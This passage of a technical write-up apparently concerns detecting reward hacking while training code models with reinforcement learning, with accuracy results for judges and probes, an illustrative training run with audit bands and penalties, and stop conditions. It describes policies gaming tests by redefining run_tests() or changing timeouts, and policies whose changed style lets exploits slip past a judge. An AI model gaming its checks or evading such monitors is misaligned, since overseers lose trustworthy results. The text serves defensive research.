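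Accuracy also depended on the kind of hack. Among models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were right on at least 98% of examples in the category for rewriting the code that computes the reward. They were right on only 54% to 72% of examples in the category for manipulating the surrounding environment, such as by changing a timeout, though that category had at most 43 examples.

On two datasets of long tool-use sessions, the same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the other sources, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. The weakest model, however, was more accurate on the tool-use sessions. The datasets differ in length, format and type of hack, so the cause is unclear. If a training run mixes tasks, a single calibration curve for all of them could be badly wrong on each.

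These tests use fixed data, and the earlier comparison of GLM 5.1 with Qwen3 235B showed how poorly such tests predict a detector's performance once a policy trains against it. GLM 5.1 did better than Qwen3 235B in training, though it had the lowest initial accuracy of the four judges that Wong and colleagues tested. Letting the judges reason before answering raised Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training and lowered GLM 5.1's.

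This is partly because the policy's style changes. An explanation followed the code in 5% of exploits from runs without a judge and 29% of exploits from runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge. That judge was slightly more likely to miss exploits with an explanation, and a test set collected before training contains few of them.

A probe trained on the right exploit can still be specific to the runs that supplied its data. Wong and colleagues saw their run_tests() probe drift, with an average fall of 0.32, in runs with new random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems. They saw no such drift when they repeated the three runs that had supplied the probe's training data. A short pilot run against the detector, followed by fresh labels, is therefore a better test than any benchmark.

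### A worked run

The run below is an illustration, and nobody has tested this combination of choices. It uses the run_tests() environment with 256 rollouts per step. The detector is a separate, frozen model. Before the run, the trainer uses the real tests to label several hundred passing programs and fits a Platt curve.

Suppose that in a typical early batch, 51 programs are honest successes and 13 are exploits. The trainer sorts these 64 passing programs into three bands by their calibrated probability of being an exploit:

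| Band | Honest | Exploits | Reward | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 43 | 1 | 3.5 | 5% |
| 10% to 80% | 7 | 4 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Above 80% | 1 | 8 | −2.5 | 10% |

Failed programs keep their ordinary reward, however suspicious they look. Programs in the middle band all get 3.5 − 6h, with h equal to 4/11, so the policy gains nothing by making a program look slightly less suspicious within that band. Audited programs get 3.5 if they are honest and −2.5 if they are exploits. The trainer doesn't apply inverse weights to audited programs in the update, because they add noise, but it uses those weights to estimate overall error rates and to refit the curve every 20 steps.

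Leaving audits aside, an exploit receives an average reward of −0.9, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure and 3.1 for an honest success, so hacking is worse on average than failing honestly. But the exploit in the lowest band still receives the full 3.5, and the average doesn't indicate whether the policy is learning to produce more exploits like it. The trainer therefore also audits programs that look safe. The guarantee behind Moya and colleagues' audits likewise covers only accepted rollouts that have some chance of being selected.

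Experiments by Li and colleagues support the reward of −2.5, but only for exploits that a reliable check had confirmed. No experiment supports the band limits of 10% and 80%, the single reward for the middle band, the three audit rates or the 20-step interval. The trainer can test the settings before the run by applying them to a labeled sample of groups and adding up the advantages that exploits would receive. In 33 of 39 runs by Li and colleagues, the sign of a similar total correctly predicted whether hacking would persist.

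During training, the trainer logs these quantities over each period of 20 steps:

| Quantity | Normal reading | Reading that stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: passing programs in the upper two bands | 31% | Above 60% |
| Exploits among audited programs in the lowest band | 1 in 44 | 5 or more in 44 |
| Honest programs among audited ones in the highest band | 2 in 18 | 6 or more in 18 |
| Groups without signal | The share in the first 20 steps | Twice that share |
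| Honest success rate on held-out problems | 20%, then rising | Below 15%, or falling twice in a row while training reward rises |

These limits are guesses too, though simple statistics can guide them. An audit of 44 programs from the lowest band will include five or more exploits less than 1% of the time if 1 in 44 programs in that band is an exploit, and about 95% of the time if the share has risen to 1 in 5.

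Measuring the honest success rate requires disabling the loophole, as Wong and colleagues did. When they tested for hacking, they changed the name of the test function so that a policy couldn't succeed just by always defining run_tests().

The checks have to continue for the whole run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a judge that gave a bonus for a known flaw, such as self-praise. In the six runs where hacking appeared, it began between steps 68 and 478. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of these runs, while an agent that compared early rollouts with late ones found it in all six. The trainer should therefore keep a sample from the first steps and look for features that have since become common among the highest-scoring programs.

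When a reading crosses its limit, the trainer goes back to a checkpoint from before the change and labels a larger sample. If the highest band has filled with honest programs, recalibrating may be enough. If exploits have spread in the lowest band, recalibrating won't separate them from the honest programs with the same scores, so the trainer needs to repair the tests or add a different kind of detector before resuming training.
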